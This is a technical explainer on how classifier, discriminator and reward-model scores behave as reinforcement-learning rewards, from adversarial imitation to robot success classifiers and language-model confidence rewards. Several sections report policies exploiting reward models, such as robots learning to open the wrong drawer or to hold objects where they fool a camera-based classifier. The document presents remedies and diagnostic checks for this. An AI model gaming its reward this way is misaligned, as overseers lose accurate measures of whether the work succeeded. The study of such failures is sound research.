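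Some motion rewards are not presented as probabilities. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) trains discriminators with hinge loss and describes their output as a score between −1 and 1, not a probabilistic result. The reward e^D that Tang and colleagues compute from their critic's raw score is not a probability either. With an ordinary Wasserstein critic, adding 1 to every output would multiply this reward by about 2.7 without changing the loss, so its weight relative to the task reward would be arbitrary. Tang and colleagues avoid this by using a tanh in the loss, which makes the loss change when the outputs are shifted.

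Some newer methods don't train a discriminator alongside the policy. *FMP* (2026) describes rewards based on a generative model trained on the motion data in advance. This model can stay fixed while the policy learns, so the reward doesn't shift the way a discriminator's score does.

### The same ranking can give different returns

Suppose an agent can take one of two paths, each with two steps. Both steps of path A score 0.6, and the steps of path B score 0.8 and 0.45. The table shows the total rewards for each path, without discounting.

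| Reward per step | Path A | Path B | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.20 | 1.25 | B |
| ln D | −1.02 | −1.02 | equal |
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.83 | 2.21 | B |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.81 | 1.19 | B |
| D(2 − D), the motion-prior formula | 1.68 | 1.66 | A |
| D after doubling the log-odds | 1.385 | 1.342 | A |

In the last row, a developer has replaced the sigmoid with a tanh rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which changes the scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45 to 0.94, 0.69 and 0.40. Their order is the same, but the agent now does better on path A. Temperature scaling or Platt scaling can have the same effect, so recalibrating a discriminator can change what a policy learns from it.

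Calibration doesn't determine which formula to use, because the first five rows start from the same scores and still give different results. The sums also have different meanings. If the scores are calibrated, 1.25 is the expected number of expert steps among two steps with these scores, so it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

Adding the logarithms of the scores gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is 0.36 for both paths. It would be the probability that both steps came from the expert if the sources of the two steps were independent. In imitation learning, however, a whole path comes from one source. If the steps are independent once the source is known, their density ratios multiply, giving 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for path A and 4 × 0.82 = 3.27 for path B. With equal shares of expert and policy paths, the probability that the whole path came from the expert is then 0.69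 for A and 0.77 for B. Only the log-odds reward adds up to the log-odds of this probability.

### Rewards that prolong or shorten an episode

Adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes are equally long, this doesn't change how policies rank. But many episodes end when a robot falls or reaches a goal, and the agent normally receives no reward afterwards. A reward that is always positive then favours prolonging the episode (survival bias), and one that is always negative favours ending it (termination bias).

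*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which takes two steps. Another policy goes from the middle back to the start once before it reaches the goal, so it takes four steps.

Half of the expert's steps go from start to middle, and half from middle to goal. For the looping policy, the shares are one half and one quarter, with the remaining quarter going back to the start. The optimal discriminator therefore gives these scores and rewards:

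| Step | D | −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| start → middle | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 0.693 |
| middle → goal | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 | 1.099 |
| middle → start | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the returns are

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

The looping policy earns more, even though the discriminator is optimal and classifies the backward step perfectly. The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms, but the base doesn't affect the comparison. The expert would earn more only if the first reward were less than about 2% of the second.

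Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a more general condition. Suppose every expert action earns R, every other action earns 0, and the agent is one action away from finishing. Finishing earns R. Alternating between a wrong action and an expert action forever earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

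This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. With the common value of 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

The reward ln D has the opposite problem. A walking robot that matches the expert perfectly has D = 0.5 and receives −0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, a very long walk has a return of about −69. If the robot falls at once and the discriminator scores that step 0.001, the return is −6.9, so the total penalty for falling is a tenth of the penalty for walking perfectly.

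Termination bias can also look like successful imitation. Jena and colleagues trained agents on small grid worlds with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. With ln D as the reward, the agents still learned to reach the goal in the simpler worlds, because reaching it was the only way to stop the penalties. In worlds where an agent could also end the episode by opening the wrong door or touching lava, the agents learned poor policies with ln D even when the discriminator was trained.

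### Two ways to reduce the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the implicit zero at the end of an episode by treating the end as a state that continues forever and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. In the three-state example, suppose this state has D = 0.5 and the other rewards stay the same. The state then gives a reward of 0.693 at every later step, or 69.3 in total from the moment the agent arrives. The expert arrives after two steps and the looping policy after four, so their returns become 69.7 and 69.0, and the expert's path is better.

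This method doesn't distinguish between endings. Jena and colleagues point out that an agent can collect the same final reward by touching lava as by reaching the goal. They recommend the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. If expert actions earn R and all others −R, an agent that loops before the last step earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing. In their grid worlds with several endings, this reward did better than the alternatives.

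However, the argument assumes the agent already earns R for most of its actions. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy from the expert, so this reward is mostly negative and agents learn to end episodes early.

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found strong evidence of this problem. They compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, using five expert demonstrations per task. The table gives normalised returns for six of the formulas. A return near 1 means successful imitation.

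| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| D² | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| ln D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

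All the formulas work on HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose standard versions have episodes of fixed length. On the other four tasks, an episode can end early, for example when the robot falls, and the formulas that give negative rewards fail. This pattern fits termination bias well. Termination bias also explains why Wang and Li's conclusion about ln D − ln(1 − D) differs from that of Jena and colleagues. Most of the simulated robots that fail with this reward have to stay upright, while the agents in the grid worlds have to finish.

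The reward e^D runs from 1 to about 2.7 as the discriminator's score D goes from 0 to 1, so even a step scored as certainly not the expert's earns more than a third of the maximum. Wang and Li suggest that this guaranteed reward harms learning early in training.

### What this means for tanh and sigmoid

A tanh output t = 2p − 1 and a sigmoid output p contain the same information about a step, but they give different returns:

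sum of t = 2 × (sum of p) − T.

Using t as the reward is therefore equivalent to using p and subtracting half a point at every step. Ten steps with p = 0.4 total 4 on the sigmoid scale and −2 on the tanh scale, while three steps with p = 0.9 total 2.7 and 2.4. The longer episode therefore has the higher total on the sigmoid scale but the lower total on the tanh scale.

For a policy that matches the expert, with γ = 0.99, the discounted return from an episode that never ends is 50 with p, 0 with t and 75 with the motion-prior formula. Early in training, when the discriminator correctly classifies nearly every policy step, p is close to 0 and t is close to −1. The sigmoid reward then gives the policy little incentive to continue or end the episode, while the tanh reward favours ending it at once. Wang and Li did not test a tanh reward, but the failures of ln D − ln(1 − D), which is also negative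 below p = 0.5, suggest caution in using one for tasks where a robot can fall.

Rescaling the tanh output to run from 0 to 1 removes the negative rewards. But for the same raw score, the log-odds are double those of the sigmoid, as in the last row of the two-path table.

Some training methods cancel the offset. Zhu and Wang subtract the average return of a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's return, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If the attempts are equally long, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number has no effect, but if their lengths differ, an added constant still favours longer or shorter attempts, depending on its sign.

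### Why logarithms magnify errors

The examples so far mostly assume accurate scores. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the classifier that provides the reward is still learning. At first the classifier gives noisy rewards, so the policy learns slowly, and a poor policy gives the classifier little useful data.

Let p be the true probability of the correct label, q the classifier's estimate and δ = q − p its error. If the errors average zero, the reward ln q is too low on average by about

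E[δ²] / (2p²),

and the variance of its error is roughly the variance of δ divided by p², plus a smaller term when errors are small compared with p. Both grow quickly as p approaches zero. Suppose the estimate is 0.04 too high half the time and 0.04 too low the other half:

| True probability | Error in ln q, estimate too high | Error in ln q, estimate too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.003 |
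| 0.05 | +0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |

With q itself as the reward, the errors would be +0.04 and −0.04 in both rows and would average zero.

Li and colleagues therefore propose the clipped linear reward

max(q − p(y), 0),

where p(y) is the base rate of the correct label y. They clip it at zero because observations caused by a label should usually make that label more likely, not less, so an estimate below the base rate is probably a mistake of the classifier.

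They tested the reward on three tasks:

- **Reading digits.** An agent moves a 4 × 4 pixel window over a cluttered 60 × 60 image, and a classifier identifies the digit.
- **Discovering skills.** An agent in a grid of four rooms receives one of 128 skill labels and has 20 steps to reach a final position that reveals the label. It can learn at most 103 distinguishable skills.
- **Counting objects.** A simulated humanoid robot walks around a table to count objects, some of which are hidden behind others.

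Agents trained with the clipped linear reward learned faster and achieved better final results on every task than those trained with a clipped logarithmic reward or a reward of 1 for a correct classification and 0 otherwise, though each comparison used only three training runs. The advantage was largest for skill discovery, as the theory predicts, because with 128 labels the probability of the correct one often starts near zero. In skill discovery, the clipped linear reward performed about as well as a more complex method that trains several classifiers and rewards disagreement between them.

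To test whether noise was the cause, Li and colleagues repeated the digit task with rewards from a classifier that had already finished training. All three rewards then performed similarly. This is good evidence that the linear reward helps by limiting the effect of the classifier's errors rather than by setting a better goal.

Clipping added about 23 skills with the linear reward but only about 1.5 with the logarithmic one, and it lowered the logarithmic reward's accuracy on the counting task by about 3.5%. A reward based on q⁶ also did badly on the digit task. It reduces noise, but it turns every estimate between 0 and 0.5 into a number near zero, so the policy receives almost the same reward for a poor observation as for a moderately useful one.

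The formula for the average error assumes that overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the digit task they nearly did, except at the very start of training. If the classifier is overconfident, they might not cancel, and then the linear reward would be biased too.

### A reward for confident mistakes

The effect of overconfidence is easier to see in a reward based on a predictor's mistakes. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, simulated two agents that move along a circular line. Each agent senses a signal when it crosses the other agent, the other agent's "shadow" or a fixed object. A small network in each agent predicts whether the next step will bring a crossing and states a confidence p. The agent's curiosity reward is

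1 − p if the prediction is right, and pⁿ if it is wrong.

If the predictor is right in a fraction a of the cases where it states confidence p, the expected reward is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)pⁿ.

For a calibrated predictor, a equals p, and the expected reward is (1 − p)(p + pⁿ). The table compares this reward, for n = 2, with that of a predictor that is right only 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, calibrated | Expected reward, right 60% of the time |
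|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 0.90 | 0.171 | 0.384 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.398 |

As confidence approaches 1, the reward with a calibrated predictor approaches zero, so the agent gains little from situations it can already predict. With an overconfident predictor, the reward approaches the error rate, which is 0.4 here. At a stated confidence of 0.99, the agent receives 20 times as much reward with the overconfident predictor as with the calibrated one.

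However, calibration doesn't make the reward a measure of learning. A fair coin, for which the best possible confidence is 0.5, yields an expected reward of 0.375 per step indefinitely, even though there is nothing left to learn about it.

In the simulations, the agents first earned most of their reward by reducing the predictor's errors, and later by creating errors where its predictions were confident. The predictor kept training on data from completed episodes, but Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has limits and a policy can keep finding them. Rewards for imitating or influencing each other gave the agents a lasting preference for each other over the fixed object and the shadows, but curiosity alone did not.

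## What happens when a policy learns to raise a classifier's score

A calibrated score can be used to get better results either by selection, which means drawing several samples from a population and keeping the one with the highest score, or by optimisation, which means training a policy to produce inputs that score highly. Selection leaves the score calibrated, but optimisation can make it badly wrong even though the classifier stays the same.

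Suppose a robot's policy proposes n independent plans, a classifier's scores are exactly calibrated on such plans, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score. The choice depends only on the scores, so among plans with score v, those that would succeed are no more likely to win than those that would fail. Therefore

P(success | score = v and plan selected) = P(success | score = v) = v.

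If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all plans succeed. The highest-scoring of nine plans has an average score of 0.9 and succeeds 90% of the time.

This argument holds only if the scores are calibrated at the top of the range, where there is the least data to check them. When the highest-scoring plan is chosen from 99 instead of nine, it scores above 0.99 in 63% of cases, but a held-out set of 1,000 plans contains only about ten such scores. Suppose that plans scoring above 0.99 succeed only 90% of the time, and so fail 20 times as often as their scores imply. A sample of ten would still contain no failures 35% of the time, and the error would add only about 0.001 to the ECE.

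Training a policy to raise a classifier's score causes a different problem, because it changes which inputs receive each score. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster, and 100 camera images score 0.9. In 90 of them the mug is on the coaster, and in the other ten the gripper holds it in front of the coaster, which looks the same to the camera, so the score is calibrated. If holding the mug there is easier, a policy trained on this score may learn to do it most of the time. If 80 of every 100 images that score 0.9 then show a held mug, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 20% chance of success.

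An idealised form of training would avoid this. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. If r(τ) is the reward for a whole execution τ and β is the strength of the penalty, the exact optimum is

new probability of τ ∝ old probability of τ × e^(r(τ)/β).

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict which mistakes training will make more common. If the reward depends only on the score, the probabilities of two executions with the same score change by the same factor, so the mix of successes and failures at each score stays the same, as it does in selection. Real training adjusts a network's weights, which changes the probabilities of many executions at once and can produce behaviour that the old policy almost never showed. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as only a first approximation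 when they retrain a whole network.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing between finished executions requires only a correct ranking, while using the score as a training reward sets the strictest requirements for the score.

### Exploiting a fixed classifier

The simplest way to get a reward from a classifier is to train it once on examples of success and failure, freeze it, and reward the policy with the logarithm of the predicted probability of success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain that the policy can then reach states unlike any in the training data, some of which get high scores by mistake. They argue that only a set of failure examples covering the whole state space would rule this out.

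Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy called VICE, which keeps training the classifier. The user supplies examples of successful states but no failures. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's examples (label 1) from the policy's states (label 0).
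3. Update the policy with the new scores.

If the policy finds a state that the classifier mistakenly scores highly, that state soon appears many times with label 0, and its score falls. This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that was trained once, with states from a random policy as failures. They also trained policies on the true success signal, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, for policies trained to reach the goal at least once.

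| Simulated task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it ended up further away on average than it began. The difference in the maze is small compared with the variation between runs. On the other two tasks VICE did better than the true signal, probably because its reward rises as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until the robot gets there.

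VICE learns what success looks like only from the user's examples, and in these experiments it needed 500 to 10,000 of them. Singh and colleagues reduced this number by having a person label some of the images the robot collects. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person the image with the highest score since the last query, and the person says whether it shows a success. Choosing the images with the most uncertain scores worked less well, because the aim is to find false positives, and only images with high scores can be false positives.

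In tests of the method, a real robot arm learned from camera images, with 80 success examples per task. The questions covered less than half a percent of the robot's steps, and training took 90 minutes to four hours.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
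| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from ten trials, so a rate of 100% is imprecise. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time. But the fixed classifier failed in all 30 trials, and that difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. The two remedies complement each other because VICE uses every state the robot visits but labels the robot's successes as failures, while the person's labels are correct but few.

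### When unfamiliar states score too low

A classifier can also score unfamiliar states too low. Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a maze and the success examples are in the opposite corner. Early in training, the classifier has been trained only on states near the start, labelled 0, and states at the goal, labelled 1. It can separate the two perfectly, so continued training pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1, with a sharp boundary somewhere between the start and the goal. Nearly every state the robot can reach then scores close to zero, so the reward doesn't indicate which direction is better.

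Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, found that the usual ways of smoothing a classifier, such as stopping training early, can make this worse. The reward then has a slope, but it may lead the robot into a dead end that is close to the goal only in straight-line distance. Kamar, Üre and Ünal (2022), in *GAN-based Intrinsic Exploration For Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related objection to using a discriminator to recognise new states, which is that its output on unseen states is an unreliable exploration bonus.

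MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with a method called conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state s, CNML asks how easily the classifier could learn either label for it:

1. Add s to the training data with label 1, train the classifier until it converges, and record the probability a that it gives to label 1 at s.
2. Add s with label 0 instead, train again from the original data, and record the probability b that it gives to label 0 at s.
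3. Use a/(a + b) as the score.

If s resembles many states with label 0, one extra example with label 1 barely changes the classifier, so a is small and the score is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so a and b are both close to 1 and the score is about 0.5. Such a state therefore gets a higher reward than one the robot has visited many times without success.

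The calculation is exact when the classifier treats every state separately, without generalising. Suppose the data contain a state G times as a success example and N times as a state the policy visited. With one more success example, the best estimate for label 1 is a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). With one more visit, the best estimate for label 0 is b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The score is therefore

a/(a + b) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

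For a state that is not among the success examples, this is 1/(N + 2), which falls with each visit like a standard exploration bonus.

| Success examples G | Visits N | Ordinary estimate, G/(N + G) | CNML score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Scores from such classifiers are not calibrated probabilities of success, although Li and colleagues call the classifiers calibrated. A state can score 0.10 because the robot has visited it eight times, not because one attempt in ten succeeds there. A goal state that the robot has reached 90 times gets almost the same score. In practice, MURAL trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, which limits how far a goal's score can fall.

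A neural network classifier also gives higher scores to unvisited states that resemble the success examples than to those that don't, so the robot explores towards the goal rather than in all directions.

Training two classifiers to score a single state took 15 to 21 seconds on the test tasks, or four to six hours for 1,000 steps of experience. To speed this up, MURAL uses meta-learning, which trains a network in advance to find a starting point from which a single training step gives roughly the right a or b. Scoring a state then takes about 0.009 seconds, and a full round of training takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

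Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand. Over five runs per task, MURAL on average learned faster than VICE and usually reached a higher success rate. It also did better than several exploration methods that ignore the success examples, and at least about as well as a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. In the maze they examined, VICE often got stuck at points close to the goal but behind a wall. MURAL got past those points after visiting about 70% of the possible states.

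A version without meta-learning, which took a single step from an ordinary starting point, did much worse than the full method. A version that used CNML only as a general exploration bonus and left the success examples to an ordinary classifier also did much worse, so the benefit depends on combining exploration with information about the goal. The experiments did not include a real robot, and the classifiers received exact positions rather than camera images.

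### Rewarding disagreement between classifiers

Unfamiliar states cause the same problem in skill discovery, where the agent's reward depends on a discriminator recognising its skill. The discriminator has no data from new parts of the environment, so it often gives the correct skill a low probability there. The agent therefore loses reward for visiting them, even if the new states would make skills very easy to tell apart.

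Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, distinguish two reasons for an uncertain score. Several skills may lead to the same state, in which case the policy should change. Or the discriminator may have seen too few examples, in which case the agent should visit the state more often. A single discriminator's score doesn't show which reason applies.

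Their method, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators from different random starting points and adds a bonus when they disagree:

bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

H is the entropy, −Σ q ln q, which is highest when all skills are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Here is an example with two skills and two discriminators:

| Probability of skill 1 from each discriminator | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Bonus |
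|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average is 0.50 in the first two rows, but only the second suggests a lack of data. As the discriminators train on more examples from a state, their predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

Strouse and colleagues tested DISDAIN in the four-room grid described earlier, where an agent can learn at most 103 skills. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A bonus based on counting visits did about as well, but counting is impractical when the states are images. On 57 Atari games, DISDAIN also increased the number of skills learned, while a popular general-purpose exploration bonus did not help. Using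 several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little, so the gain came mainly from rewarding disagreement.

*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) applies the same bonus to robots that learn several skills from unlabelled recordings of movement. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that the bonus for a region runs out once the discriminators have enough data from it, whichever skill supplied the data. If a few skills reach the region first, the others get no bonus for reaching it.

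### What the score means when the classifier keeps training

Retraining the classifier on the policy's states makes exploitation harder, but the score no longer has a fixed meaning. Let s be the overall share of the policy's states that are successes, and t(x) the share of successes among its visits to a particular input x. Suppose the user's examples are distributed like the policy's own successes. An input x is then t(x)/s times as common among the examples as among the policy's states. With an equal mixture of the two, the best score D satisfies

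D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = t(x)/s.

The score therefore compares an input's chance of success with the policy's current average.

| Policy's success share s | Score of a certain success (t = 1) | Score of an input with an even chance (t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.36 |

As the policy improves, the score for the same image of a successful result falls from 0.99 to almost 0.5. A developer who watched only the scores of successful images might conclude that the policy was getting worse. The meaning of a fixed threshold also changes. With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier accepts any image with more than a 6% chance of showing a success when s is 1%, but it rejects even certain successes once s is above 18%.

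The formula t(x) = s·D(x)/(1 − D(x)) recovers the probability of success, but estimating s, the policy's overall success rate, requires checking a sample of its results. The formula also assumes that the classifier is close to its optimum and that the user's examples resemble the policy's successes. If all the examples show a book in the left slot of a shelf, a book in the right slot gets a low score even though it is equally successful.

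The original version of VICE is designed to avoid this problem. Fu and colleagues write the discriminator as D = p/(p + π), where π is the known probability of the policy's action and p is a separate learned function. In theory, p converges to the probability of success, up to scale, and changes in the policy alter D rather than p. The theory describes the end of training, so it doesn't justify reading p that way while p and the policy are still changing.

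A fixed classifier's scores keep their meaning for the population on which the developer checked them, but the policy's behaviour may move outside that population. Labels from a person always refer to actual success, and the developer can collect new ones from the policy's current behaviour. But Singh and colleagues request labels only for the highest-scoring images, so their labelled set is not a random sample, and a classifier trained on it may not be calibrated for the images the robot usually sees. Measuring calibration would require labels for a separate random sample.

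### Current practice in robot learning

Many robot developers still use fixed classifiers. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a software package that offers both a fixed classifier and VICE. *PAKT* (2026), in which a robot learns assembly tasks such as inserting computer memory, trains one classifier per task and gives a reward of 1 when the sigmoid output is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. *VLAW* (2026) asks a vision–language model, which takes images and text as input, whether the robot succeeded. The model's plain yes-or-no answers reported success too often, so the developers count an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives.

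A threshold removes the incentive to push a score from 0.9 to 0.99, but the policy can still exploit any failure that scores above it. If the classifier is calibrated, a threshold of 0.85 guarantees that at least 85% of accepted cases are successes, but that guarantee holds only for the population used to check calibration.

*GroundedDream* (2026) trains policies on attempts generated by a world model, a network that predicts the robot's camera images. A classifier labels each generated attempt as a success or failure, using a threshold chosen on separate data. It was right on 468 of 500 simulated test attempts. It missed 8 of the 276 successes, so it must have accepted 24 of the 224 failures, or 11%. Only 15 attempts were available for testing on each real-robot task, and a classifier that errs 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 15 attempts. The final success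 rates come from actual executions, so the classifier's errors can harm training but can't inflate the reported results.

Other developers use a general reward model for many tasks. Liang and colleagues tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked finished attempts well enough to choose among them, but their scores during an attempt tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. One common measure checks whether scores rise during a video, so a program that bases its score only on elapsed time gets a perfect result. When the camera didn't show the result of an attempt, no evaluator reported that the view was inadequate.

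Such errors can mislead a policy. According to *RoboReward* (2026), a leading vision–language model gave a perfect score of 5 to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *Robometer* (2026) reports that *RoboReward*'s own reward model often gave the top score when a robot handled the wrong object. In one experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training although the policy never completed the task.

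*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes exploitation from weak rewards by comparing predicted success with true success. If predicted success is high and true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward was too weak or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 failed mostly because policies exploited their rewards, while the paper's own specialised model more often failed because its rewards were too weak or noisy.

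A policy can also exploit a reward model while its true success rate is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues used frozen reward models to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
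|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True state of the drawer, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. The share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer in simulation, compared with 10.0% after training on the true state.

Before training, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts was only 0.54, close to chance. Its scores were also too high on average. The mean predicted probability of success was 32% before training, when the true rate was 17%, and about 46% afterwards, when the true rate was 27%.

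The exponential formula explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. When the penalty for changing the policy is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so both replaced attempts that achieved little.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer runs the initial policy, labels the results, and compares the average reward of each kind of mistake with that of the attempts it could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The studies covered only two tasks, and the developer has to know which mistakes to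 label.

They also tested a repair for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and Robometer scores the new images. On the initial policy's attempts, this lowers the average reward for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9, about the same as with the true state. The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can move the objects back.

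When no simulator is available, developers can add examples of failure to the reward model's training data. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) compares four sources of such examples for Robometer, including ten recorded attempts per task by the robot's own policy. It then trains a real robot using each adapted model along with a person's label for whether each attempt succeeded.

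## Confidence and probe scores as rewards for language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, and a reward scores its finished answer. That reward can come from a separate model of human preferences, the model's own token probabilities, a confidence score that the model writes, or a probe. Most of these scores resemble probabilities, but only some estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

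### Preference reward models

Many developers train a reward model on human comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer an unbounded score r, and training fits the formula

P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an answer with score r a hidden strength of e^r and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength. He notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

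The sigmoid therefore gives a probability for a pair of answers, not for a single answer. The reward model's scores, like a Wasserstein critic's, have no natural zero. If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is σ(1), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% and the same training loss, but the sigmoid of the first answer's score alone would be 0.88 for a score of 2 and almost exactly 1 for a score of 102.

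Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. A score of 3 on a history question and a score of 1 on a maths question therefore don't show which answer is better. A preference also doesn't imply correctness, because an annotator can prefer one wrong answer to another 90% of the time.

Developers train an outcome reward model with log loss on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so its sigmoid output estimates the probability that a single answer from the training mixture is correct. Lambert notes that training on the score differences between paired correct and incorrect answers instead produces a preference model, even though the labels are about correctness.

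Many outcome reward models estimate, after every token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and the product among the ways to combine these estimates. The product is not the probability of a correct answer, because the estimates all refer to the same event. For example, if ten estimates are each 0.9, their product is about 0.35, but the estimated chance of a correct answer is 90% every time.

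### Rewards from a model's own certainty

Human comparisons and correct answers are expensive, so some researchers use the model's own certainty as the reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind, Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, which for one token is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σ ln(V·pⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the model's probability for token j, and U gives every token the same probability. The reward for an answer is the average over its tokens.

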